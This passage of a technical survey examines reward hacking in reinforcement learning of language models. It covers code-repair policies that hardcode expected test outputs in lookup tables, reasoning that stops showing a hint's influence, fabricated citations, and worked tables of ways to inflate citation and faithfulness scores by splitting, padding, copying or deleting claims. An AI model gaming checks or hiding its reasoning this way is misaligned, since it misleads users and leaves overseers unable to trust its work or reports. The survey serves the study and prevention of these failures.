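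In the experiment most relevant to reward hacking, two Gemma models repaired faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. A model could cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs in a lookup table. The smaller model's pass rate on visible tests approached 100% under standard GRPO and all four methods, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common in every case, so none of the methods stopped the hacking.

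Under standard GRPO, the reasoning usually described an ordinary bug fix and almost never showed the lookup table. CoT Gradient, the full block and the disturbed prompt made the table appear there much more often, but blocking only the learning signal did not. The measure counted lookup-table solutions whose reasoning also contained lookup code. It therefore shows that the policy drafted the cheat in its reasoning, which is enough for a monitor to find it, but not that the policy admitted to cheating.

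The effect also appeared with a kind of shortcut that was absent from training. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary maths problems and then added wrong hints at test time. Policies trained with standard GRPO followed the hints about as often as those trained with CoT Gradient, and the two were about equally accurate when no hint was given. As standard GRPO training went on, the reasoning showed the hint's influence less and less often. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning showed that influence in about 90% of the answers that followed a hint.

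## Citation checks and whether evidence is used

Suppose the search agent from the *Metropolis* example writes "Lang was born in Vienna" and cites a web page. A designer can check that citation in at least five ways. The table lists these checks from weakest to strongest, and its last column gives a way to pass each check while failing the next.

| Question | Typical verifier | How to pass it and fail the next |
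|---|---|---|
| Does the citation parse? | Rule | Cite an invented identifier in the right format |
| Does it point to a retrieved document? | Rule | Cite a page from the search results about the film's restoration |
| Is the document relevant to the claim? | LLM judge | Cite a page on Lang's career that never mentions a birthplace |
| Does the document support the claim? | LLM judge | Write "Vienna" from memory, then attach a page that agrees |
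| Did the policy rely on the document? | Experiment that alters the document | |

A judge has to read the claim and the cited page together to check whether the page is relevant and supports the claim. To check whether the policy relied on the page, the designer has to change the page and see whether the policy's output changes. Reading the finished text isn't enough, because a sentence written from memory can be identical to one taken from the page.

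A policy can rely on a page and still misread it, so reliance does not guarantee that the page supports the claim. Reliance matters more in training than to the reader of a single answer, who can compare the claim with the page however the policy arrived at it. In training, a policy that earns reward by attaching citations to what it already remembers may never learn to correct its memory when a page contradicts it.

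### Citing works that do not exist

A model that answers without a search tool has no list of retrieved documents, so it can cite works that do not exist. The invented case names in the legal experiment showed that structural checks offer little protection against this. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models cite nonexistent works at successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Naboulsi registered the predictions before querying any model.

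The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third have well-known sources, a third have real but obscure sources, and the rest have no correct citation. Twelve open models answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 responses. The models came from three families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), a version after preference optimization (learning from comparisons between answers), and the final release.

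Each citation was looked up in databases of papers and court cases, and an LLM judge with web access rechecked those the databases did not confirm. A response counted as fabricated if any of its citations was fabricated. A response that cited nothing counted as honest.

On questions with obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The prompt also had a large effect.

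| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Post-trained models had a fabrication rate of about 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer but didn't mention sources, so length explains only part of the rise. Naboulsi later added three models. The rise in post-trained models hardly changed, but the one new base model also fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7%, up from 47.8%), so the fall doesn't hold for every base model. Base models' fabrication rates are also low partly because these models rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of one base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final release.

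Whether this is reward hacking depends on what caused it. The hypothesis is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, and a scorer that doesn't check sources rewards invented ones as much as real ones. Naboulsi built such a scorer from four surface features of citations, and it scored the final release higher than the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the scorer was mostly counting citations. But it was apparently trained on examples labelled by whether a post-trained model wrote them, so the result shows that citation count distinguishes post-trained models from base models. It doesn't show that real reward models favour answers with more citations.

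Two other findings count against the hypothesis. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest, but it rose about as fast on well-known ones. Also, about 80% of the total rise, measured in log-odds, had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates examples and earns no reward. The last stage, which was reinforcement learning for two of the three families, added nothing.

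A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so when asked for two sources, they write two, whether or not they know any. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the training reward. For example, two runs could start from the same model, with one rewarded for citing any work and the other only for citing works that exist.

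The absolute rates are also rough. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. Checking that a source exists anywhere is much harder than checking a search agent's citation, which only has to match an identifier in the agent's own search results.

### A reward for supported citations

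Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter search agent to write long research reports. Most of its reward came from a rubric that changed during training. A separate citation reward covered the first four questions in the table above, and its verifier scored the final report claim by claim:

1. Divide the report into claims and note which retrieved passages each one cites.
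2. Compute $R_{\text{id}}$, the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage. With no citations, it is 0.
3. For each cited claim, ask an LLM judge whether the cited text supports it fully ($r = 1$), partly ($r = 0.5$) or not at all ($r = 0$), and whether the text is relevant ($p = 1$) or not ($p = 0$).
4. For each uncited claim, set $p = 1$. Set $r = 1$ if the judge thinks the claim needs no citation, and $r = 0$ if it does.
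5. Score each claim as $f = 2rp/(r+p)$, or 0 if both are zero, and average the scores to get $\bar F$.

The citation reward is then

$$R_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\bar F + 0.4\,R_{\text{id}}$$

Here is a made-up report with ten claims, in which each cited claim has its own source.

| Claims | Support $r$ | Relevance $p$ | Score each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
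| 2 cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 citing a relevant page that does not support it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 citing an invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 uncited that needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 uncited that needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is $\bar F = 6.33/10 = 0.633$. Seven of the eight identifiers are real, so $R_{\text{id}} = 0.875$, and the reward is $0.6 \times 0.633 + 0.4 \times 0.875 = 0.73$. (This assumes that a judge with no text to read marks the claim as unsupported and irrelevant.)

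A policy could raise that score without correcting any of the faulty claims.

| Change to the report | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Attach 12 more retrieved pages to the supported claims | 0.76 |
| Split each of the 4 fully supported claims into 3 | 0.83 |
| Add 10 safe claims that the cited pages support | 0.84 |
| Add 10 uncited sentences that need no citation | 0.84 |
| Delete the 3 claims that score zero | 0.94 |

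Attaching more pages to a claim helps it pass the citation check because the judge reads them all as one text, so a relevant page can make up for irrelevant ones. Deleting the worst claims may improve the response itself, unless one of them answered the question.

These figures are calculated from the formula and show only what the reward would favour. Shao and colleagues do not report that the policy split claims or padded its reports with safe ones. The hack they mention is copying retrieved text word for word. The rubric also scored each report's content, so padding that made a report worse could have lowered its content score.

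One of the paper's sample reports, about a gene variant linked to a rare kind of migraine, does look padded. It states five times, in slightly different words, that such migraines are associated with gain-of-function variants, and it cites the same hospital web page each time. If the verifier extracted these as five claims, each could earn full marks. One report isn't enough to show that the reward caused the repetition, since the starting model may have written this way too.

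The identifier term has a different weakness. A report still earns 0.4 if every claim cites an irrelevant retrieved page. But once every rollout in a group copies identifiers correctly, the term no longer affects the advantages, so it can teach the policy only to copy identifiers.

### What happened to DR Tulu's citations

During reinforcement learning, citation precision on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The benchmark was judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and training by GPT-4.1-mini, so the policy had not simply learned one judge's quirks. Coverage of the benchmark's rubric also rose, from 81.4 to 92.4, so the reports did not improve their citations by omitting content. Changing the judge gives less protection against claim splitting than against learned quirks, and claim splitting could raise any score that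 averages over claims.

The citation reward was active for only part of training, which makes its contribution harder to judge. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving and its many judge calls slowed training. To test whether it still mattered, they continued training to step 1,300 both with and without it. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without, which suggests that the reward was no longer needed. But citation performance later dropped in the main run, and the team turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to the end. The 650-step comparison was apparently too short to reveal a slow decline.

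Support checks can also become mere relevance checks when the judge lacks the source text. One claim-checking prompt that Shao and colleagues print instructs the judge to count a source as supporting if only its title is available and the title suggests the paper is likely relevant. Under that rule, a page titled "The life of Fritz Lang" would count as support for any claim about where he was born.

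### Tool-call hacking

DR Tulu's rewards do not test whether the model uses the evidence it retrieves. Its search reward, for instance, rises with the number of non-empty queries, up to three, regardless of what they return. A policy could earn the full search reward by making three non-empty queries and ignoring the results.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. The paper limits the term to retrieval tools. A failed calculation or program usually produces a visible error or a wrong value, while ignoring a retrieved document produces no such sign.

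Their first evidence is narrowing tool use. They retrained an existing search agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and rewards for format and correct answers only. To track tool use they computed a normalized entropy,

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. It equals 1 when the policy uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. For the policy trained with format and answer rewards, the entropy fell during training. With the larger tool set, the trained policy made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it finds. With three tools in total, those shares would give an entropy of about 0.22.

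Narrow tool use is weak evidence of hacking. A policy might settle on web search because search works best, and a policy that spreads its calls evenly might still ignore every result. The near-disappearance of browsing is more suspicious because it means the policy worked almost entirely from short search snippets. Even with the extra tools, this agent's judged accuracy was lower than the original agent's on five of seven benchmarks.

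In a second, more direct test, the team replaced the text of the tool's response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would check something else, while the policy trained with their method wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. They describe the contrast as robust across queries but give no rate. Their policy also had an advantage because it had been trained to judge whether tool responses were useful, sometimes with the text swapped for something irrelevant.

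### How Proof-of-Use rewards reliance

Ma and colleagues give every retrieved passage an identifier. From the second step on, the policy must begin its reasoning by stating whether the last tool response was helpful ("yes" or "no") and which passages it is using. Three rewards are based on these statements.

The **stepwise citation reward** gives a step +1 if its tags parse, its citations match its verdict (at least one for "yes", none for "no"), and every cited identifier appears in the last response. Otherwise the step gets −1. The rollout gets the average over its steps, or 0 if it never used a tool. The reward checks only parsing and retrieval, so a policy could score +1 at every step by always writing "yes" and citing the first passage, or by always writing "no" and citing nothing.

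**Corruption test.** The trainer picks one valid step from the rollout and changes the evidence behind it. If the policy wrote "yes", unrelated text replaces the cited passages. If it wrote "no", a model-written passage that looks relevant replaces one of the results. With $q$ as the probability of "yes" given the real response and $q'$ as the probability given the altered one, the reward is

$$R_{\text{pt}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the policy wrote "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the policy wrote "no"} \end{cases}$$

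The policy receives a reward of 0.7 if its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when its evidence is removed, and no reward if its confidence stays at 0.9. The test takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to write anything new.

**Answer reward.** GPT-4o-mini scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer ($R_{\text{sup}}$), and a judge compares the answer with the reference ($R_{\text{cor}}$). The two are mixed as

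$$R_{\text{a}} = \alpha R_{\text{sup}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{cor}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ falls as the policy's recent answers become more accurate, so training shifts from supported answers to correct ones.

A rollout with a broken format receives −1, and any other receives the average of its three rewards. Late in training, when $\alpha$ is close to zero, a rollout with flawless citations, 0.7 on the corruption test and a correct answer receives $(1 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.90$. With a wrong answer, it receives 0.57. A policy that answers correctly from memory without searching gets nothing for citations or corruption, so it receives 0.33. This strongly discourages answering from memory, but it also gives a well-cited wrong answer a higher reward than a correct uncited one.

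### Do better answers show that the policy uses evidence?

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstrations from GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, two sets of questions that need several searches. The table gives the share of final answers that an LLM judge accepted. The second column shows DeepResearcher retrained with the larger tool set, and the third shows the Proof-of-Use model before reinforcement learning.

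| Benchmark | DeepResearcher, more tools | Demonstrations only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use averages 7.2 points more than the retrained DeepResearcher. The average gain is 4.6 points on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer without a judge, so the improvement does not depend entirely on how a judge scores answers.

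The new policy was also less affected by a deliberately irrelevant tool, which lowered its scores on two biomedical benchmarks by only 1.7 and 0.4 points, compared with 7.1 and 4.5 for DeepResearcher.

These results show that the new search agent is better, but they are only indirect evidence that its answers depend on what it retrieves, because accuracy can rise for other reasons, such as better queries. The comparison also mixes two changes, since the new policy started from GPT-5's demonstrations and then trained on different rewards. A cleaner baseline would start from the same demonstrations and then train on only format and answer rewards.

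The ablations have a similar limit, since they compare only training stability and performance and so do not show whether answers became more dependent on evidence. Running two corruption tests per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance. A fixed mix of the two answer scores slowed learning and lowered the maximum performance reached, and removing the answer-support score led to frequent collapse late in training.

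The definition of tool-call hacking suggests a better measurement, which is to alter the retrieved documents, let the policy finish, and count how often its final answer changes. Comparing that rate before and after training, or between Proof-of-Use and DeepResearcher, would directly test how much the policies rely on what they retrieve.

### Passing the corruption test by topic

A policy could probably pass the corruption test by recognizing whether a passage is on topic, which is a much simpler skill than using evidence. Suppose it writes "yes" whenever the passage mentions Fritz Lang and then answers from memory. When unrelated text replaces the passage, its confidence drops sharply and it earns the full reward. When it has written "no" and the trainer inserts a passage about Lang, its confidence rises sharply and it earns the reward again. The test therefore measures sensitivity to relevance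 when the policy gives its verdict, and doesn't measure the reasoning or the answer that follow.

The inserted passages have to look relevant but need not be true, so a policy that correctly disregarded a false passage would earn less than one that relied on it. The reward also grows with the size of the change, which favours extreme confidence. A cautious policy that moves from 0.7 to 0.1 earns 0.6, while an overconfident one that moves from 0.99 to 0.01 earns 0.98.

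The policy may also earn more reward by citing too much. The trainer replaces only the cited passages, so if three of five results mention Lang's birthplace and the policy cites only one of those three, the other two remain and its confidence may barely fall. If it cites all five, all the evidence disappears. The stepwise citation reward doesn't penalize the extra citations, and they give the answer-support judge more text in which to find support. Ma and colleagues don't report any of these behaviours, which are inferred only from the reward's design.

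A smaller edit would make it harder for a policy to pass the check by responding only to the page's topic. If the trainer changed "Vienna" to "Graz" in the retrieved page, the topic would stay the same, and only a policy that read the page would change its answer. But rewarding that change would teach the policy to repeat whatever is on the page, and a careful researcher who knows that Lang was born in Vienna should doubt the edited page. Such an edit is safer for measuring whether a policy uses evidence than for rewarding it, unless the policy could not already know the fact.

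### Citations scored against labelled evidence

Citation rewards are harder to exploit when people have already marked the right evidence. In *MCite-RL*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions from images of document pages. The policy retrieves a page, crops it one or more times, then answers and draws a box around the supporting part of the page.

Two citation rewards compare these regions with the labelled one. The first scores an intermediate output, the last crop, by how much of the labelled region it covers. The second scores the final box by its overlap with the labelled region:

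$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{crop} \cap \text{label}|}{|\text{label}|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{box} \cap \text{label}|}{|\text{box} \cup \text{label}|}$$

If the labelled paragraph fills a tenth of the page, a crop of the whole page has perfect coverage, but a final box around the whole page has an overlap of only 0.1. The total reward also includes terms for retrieving the right page early and for answering correctly.

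The team removed these terms one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter policy. The table shows results on a benchmark built from Wikipedia pages.

| Rewards used | Correct answers | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| All except coverage | 57.6% | 34.5% |
| All except overlap | 54.0% | 13.2% |
| All except the two citation rewards | 54.2% | 20.6% |
| All except correct answers | 53.2% | 41.7% |

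Using the two citation rewards together raised both measures. Rewarding coverage but not overlap produced worse citations than using no citation reward, because the policy made its crops too large. The policy was exploiting a partial check on an intermediate output, and adding the overlap reward, which penalizes oversized crops, fixed the problem. The run with no reward for correct answers produced the best citations, so answering correctly and citing well still compete to some extent.

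Zhao and colleagues also asked an LLM judge whether the boxed region was enough to support the answer, a test not used in the reward. On the same benchmark, 44.8% of the policy's answers passed, compared with 22.8% for a similar agent trained without citation rewards. The citations therefore improved in how well they supported the answers as well as in their position, though more than half still failed the judge's test. With a 3-billion-parameter model, better citations did not always bring better answers. On financial documents, it answered 13.3% of questions correctly, compared with 15.2% for the same model with simple retrieval and no citation training.

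This reward avoids the weaknesses of claim-by-claim scoring because the policy gives one answer and one box, so there is no list of claims to split or pad. However, every training question needs a label, and the policy could still draw the right box around evidence it did not use.

Published papers already contain similar labels. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a citation in a scientific passage and rewarded a 4-billion-parameter policy for finding the cited paper. The policy could choose only from papers its searches had returned, so it could not invent one. Training on 350 passages raised its accuracy on newer papers from 49.4% to 59.8%. The policy gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and full reward for choosing the author's citation even if it does not support the claim.

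## Faithfulness and factuality scores

A citation check tests a claim against the page cited for it. A faithfulness score measures how much of an answer the supplied sources support, whether or not the answer cites them. A factuality score measures how much of the answer is true, judged by whatever evidence a search finds. The two scores can differ for the same answer. If the only retrieved page wrongly says Fritz Lang was born in Graz, an answer that repeats the error is faithful but false. An answer that correctly says Vienna is unfaithful, because the page doesn't support it.

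Both scores usually come from the same procedure. A program splits the answer into sentences, or a language model splits it into smaller claims, and a verifier checks each one against the evidence. The score is the fraction that pass, so an answer with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 0.8. A policy can raise this score in several ways.

| Change to the answer | Supported | Total | Score |
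|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the two unsupported claims | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Replace them with sentences copied from the source | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Delete them | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Keep only the safest claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Add ten true claims about something else | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |

### Shorter summaries

Researchers encountered some of these problems before GRPO. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained models to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. A classifier estimated the probability that the article supported the whole summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability, combined with a KL penalty. With an 11-billion-parameter policy and the weaker of two KL penalties, the share of summaries the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, while average summary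 length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words.

The policies improved partly by leaving out details. The team studied 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the policy dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the reference ones.

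For the large policy, most of the gain seems to have been real. Human raters found 56.6% of its summaries fully supported, up from 27.3% before reinforcement learning, which is about as large a rise as the classifier showed. They also thought the summaries captured the important points more often. But they were much stricter than the classifier throughout. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers or job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of these.

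### Why a support score pays for copying

A policy that writes longer answers can also copy text from its sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question from a handful of retrieved passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words lie in verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages, and as self-written otherwise.

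Copied sentences pass support checks more often than self-written ones. In answers sampled from four untrained models, the checker rejected self-written sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. In a separate collection of 131,087 sentences labelled by people, 12.2% of self-written sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so the difference isn't only a bias in the checker.

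The effect on the reward follows from simple counting. Suppose a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences are copied, and the checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the self-written ones. The copied sentences then add $\rho s_c$ to the reward and the others add $(1-\rho)s_a$, so

$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\, s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If $s_c = 0.95$ and $s_a = 0.80$, the reward at $\rho = 0.4$ is $0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.86$. If the policy copies more, so that $\rho = 0.7$, the reward rises to $0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.905$, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. The policy would have to raise $s_a$ from 0.80 to 0.875 to reach the same reward without copying more.

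Whether this is reward hacking depends on the purpose. Users of a legal search tool might want exact quotations, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain faithfulness reward suits such uses. But their prompt told the models to answer in their own words.

### Training on the score

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise $R$ and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. They tried GRPO alone, GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO with a penalty on copying, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer the answer with the higher $R$ in each pair of stored answers. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it when given only the question as its source, such as "The song was released." for a question about a song. The table shows empty sentences as a share of the supported self-written sentences. Exact match is the share of reference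 answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

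GRPO alone brought the reward close to its maximum, and by the end 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise, because the checker had accepted about 96% of this model's copied sentences before training, and copying everything at that rate would have brought the reward to only about 96. The policy probably gained the rest by writing very little and choosing the sentences the checker was most likely to accept.

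Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward differently. Its copied share fell to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact match was 0.5%.

### What the two penalties did

The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On two harder datasets that they had not trained on, the two Qwen models refused 44% to 76% of questions under this penalty. The two Llama models copied more instead.

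Theory suggests why a KL penalty would not remove the problem. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The study used $\beta = 0.04$. In the example above, heavier copying raised the reward by 0.045, so it would make an answer $e^{0.045/0.04} \approx 3.1$ times as likely relative to the alternative. An answer that earned the same 0.045 through better writing would get exactly the same boost. A stronger penalty shrinks both boosts together. This agrees with the earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty acted like stopping early, though Pham and colleagues tried only one non-zero strength.

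The copy penalty was meant to cancel the profit from copying. It subtracted $\lambda$ times the copied share of the answer, with $\lambda$ set to the measured gap $s_c - s_a$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.15$ and the reward becomes roughly

$$s_a + 0.15\rho - 0.15\rho = s_a$$

Copying no longer increases the reward, so the policy can gain only by raising $s_a$, and the easiest self-written sentences to support are those that contain no claims. The checker also seems to have counted refusals as supported. The policy refused 64.5% of questions and still scored 92.0, but it could have scored at most 35.5 if the checker had rejected every refusal. Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

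GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it raises or lowers the probability of all of them together. Pham and colleagues checked how this would affect sentences in the untrained models' answers. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5% of the well-supported sentences the models wrote themselves, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

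### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), pays for individual sentences and compares them with other sentences.

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. The copy test gives a sentence zero if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs from the passages.
3. The vacuity test gives it zero if the checker accepts it from the question alone.
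4. In the support test, the checker estimates the probability $p$ that the passages support the sentence. The credit is zero up to $p = 0.5$, and above that it is $1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$. This gives 0.58 at $p = 0.75$, 0.93 at $p = 0.95$ and 1 at certainty.
5. The method pools the sentences from all eight answers and turns their credits into advantages as GRPO does with rewards. Every token gets the advantage of its own sentence.

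Suppose a group has two answers of three sentences each. Answer 1 has two self-written sentences that the passages clearly support and one copied sentence. Answer 2 has two equally good sentences and one unsupported one. Under the ordinary reward, answer 1 scores 1 and answer 2 scores 2/3.

| Sentence | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, well supported (two) | +0.71 | +0.65 |
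| Answer 1, copied | +0.71 | −1.29 |
| Answer 2, well supported (two) | −0.71 | +0.65 |
| Answer 2, unsupported | −0.71 | −1.29 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and penalizes two good ones. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it. Training can still reinforce a bad sentence that passes the tests. It can also penalize a good sentence, because any sentence with below-average credit gets a negative advantage.

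### How well it worked

The team trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets and tested them on those two and three others, for 20 combinations of model and test dataset. Gemma-4-31B, which gave no reward in training, measured the error rate of self-written sentences. A second checker, also unused in training, counted how many were supported. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does, but without the copy and vacuity tests or the graded credit.

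| Training | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate but produces the least useful policy, so an error rate means little without a count of what the policy still writes. In all 20 combinations, ASC both lowered the error rate, by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported self-written sentences, by a median of 46%.

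Human annotators found that ASC cut the share of unsupported sentences by 25% in relative terms, less than the 38% that Gemma's figures imply for the same dataset and model. For each of 250 questions, the annotators read one self-written sentence from each model without knowing which model had written it. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B.

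Improving support did not clearly improve the answers overall. Two LLM judges preferred ASC's answers to the untrained models' 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, essentially a tie. They preferred ASC's answers to those from the policies trained with either penalty. In 75 human comparisons, ASC won 22, the untrained model won 12, and 41 were ties.

In ablations on Qwen3.5-9B, removing the copy test raised the copied share to 33.3%, above the untrained model's. Removing the vacuity test raised the share of empty sentences from 13.3% to 19.1% and doubled the error rate on one of the unseen datasets to 7.5%. Reverting to giving every sentence its answer's advantage raised the error rate on four of the five datasets, and using a simple pass-or-fail credit raised it on all five.

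### What the tests miss

The copy test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as self-written. In one of the paper's examples, a source page likens Linux to UNIX and mentions its recent popularity. The untrained model's sentence about this had 11 of its 21 words in verbatim runs of five or more, so it counted as copied. The ASC policy's sentence was almost the same, but it changed "popular" to "popularity", which shortened one run by a word. With 10 of 21 words in such runs, it counted as self-written, although it was no more original.

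There is no sign that policies learned to do this systematically. Sentences just under the copying threshold made up 9.2% of ASC's self-written sentences, compared with 11.3% of the untrained models'. ASC wrote fewer of these near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Refusals are a clearer weakness. ASC typically gives a refusal no reward, even when the passages don't contain the answer. Gemma judged that the answer was missing for 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals. The ASC policies answered most of those questions anyway, and Gemma usually preferred the refusal, with ASC winning only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. ASC therefore fixed one omission in the reward but left another, since neither version rewards a model for recognizing when to decline.

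### Credit for single facts in the reasoning

ASC scores the sentences of the final answer, while *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns finer-grained credit to the reasoning before it. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into single facts and records which tokens express each one. A verifier then scores each fact from −1 (contradicted by the supplied evidence) to +1 (supported by it).

The method also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the most relevant evidence sentences and runs the verifier again. If the verdict barely changes, it probably didn't rest on the evidence, and it gets a low weight $w$. With $A$ as the rollout's ordinary advantage and $r$ as the verifier's score, the tokens for that fact get

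$$(1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

A rollout with a correct answer and $A = 0.8$ might contain a false claim with $r = -0.9$. At $w = 0.9$, the claim's advantage is $0.08 - 0.65 = -0.57$, so training discourages it. At $w = 0.2$, the advantage is $0.64 - 0.14 = +0.50$, so training reinforces the false claim along with the rest of the rollout.

The idea has some support, since three verifiers were all more accurate on verdicts that depended more on the evidence. But the weighting may penalize pure invention too little. If no passage mentions a made-up detail, removing passages can't change the verdict much, so $w$ stays low and the detail keeps most of the rollout's advantage.

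### Precision, detail and relevance

When the policy isn't given sources, the scorer has to find evidence itself. VeriScore, a common factuality measure, uses one language model to extract the checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for each claim, and uses another model to decide whether the search results support it. The answer's precision is the share of these claims that are supported.

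Precision rewards a policy for leaving out claims that are less likely to be true. Suppose an answer has five claims that are each 95% likely to be true and five that are each 60% likely. Its expected precision is 77.5%. Dropping the five less likely claims raises it to 95%, but the expected number of true claims falls from 7.75 to 4.75.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe this incentive and a second one, towards facts that are true but beside the point. In an early experiment, a policy asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and followed this with many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage both, they used the reward

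$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, R_{\text{rel}}$$

where $S$ of the $T$ claims are supported. The second term pays for detail. In the third, $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. A malformed output gets −1.

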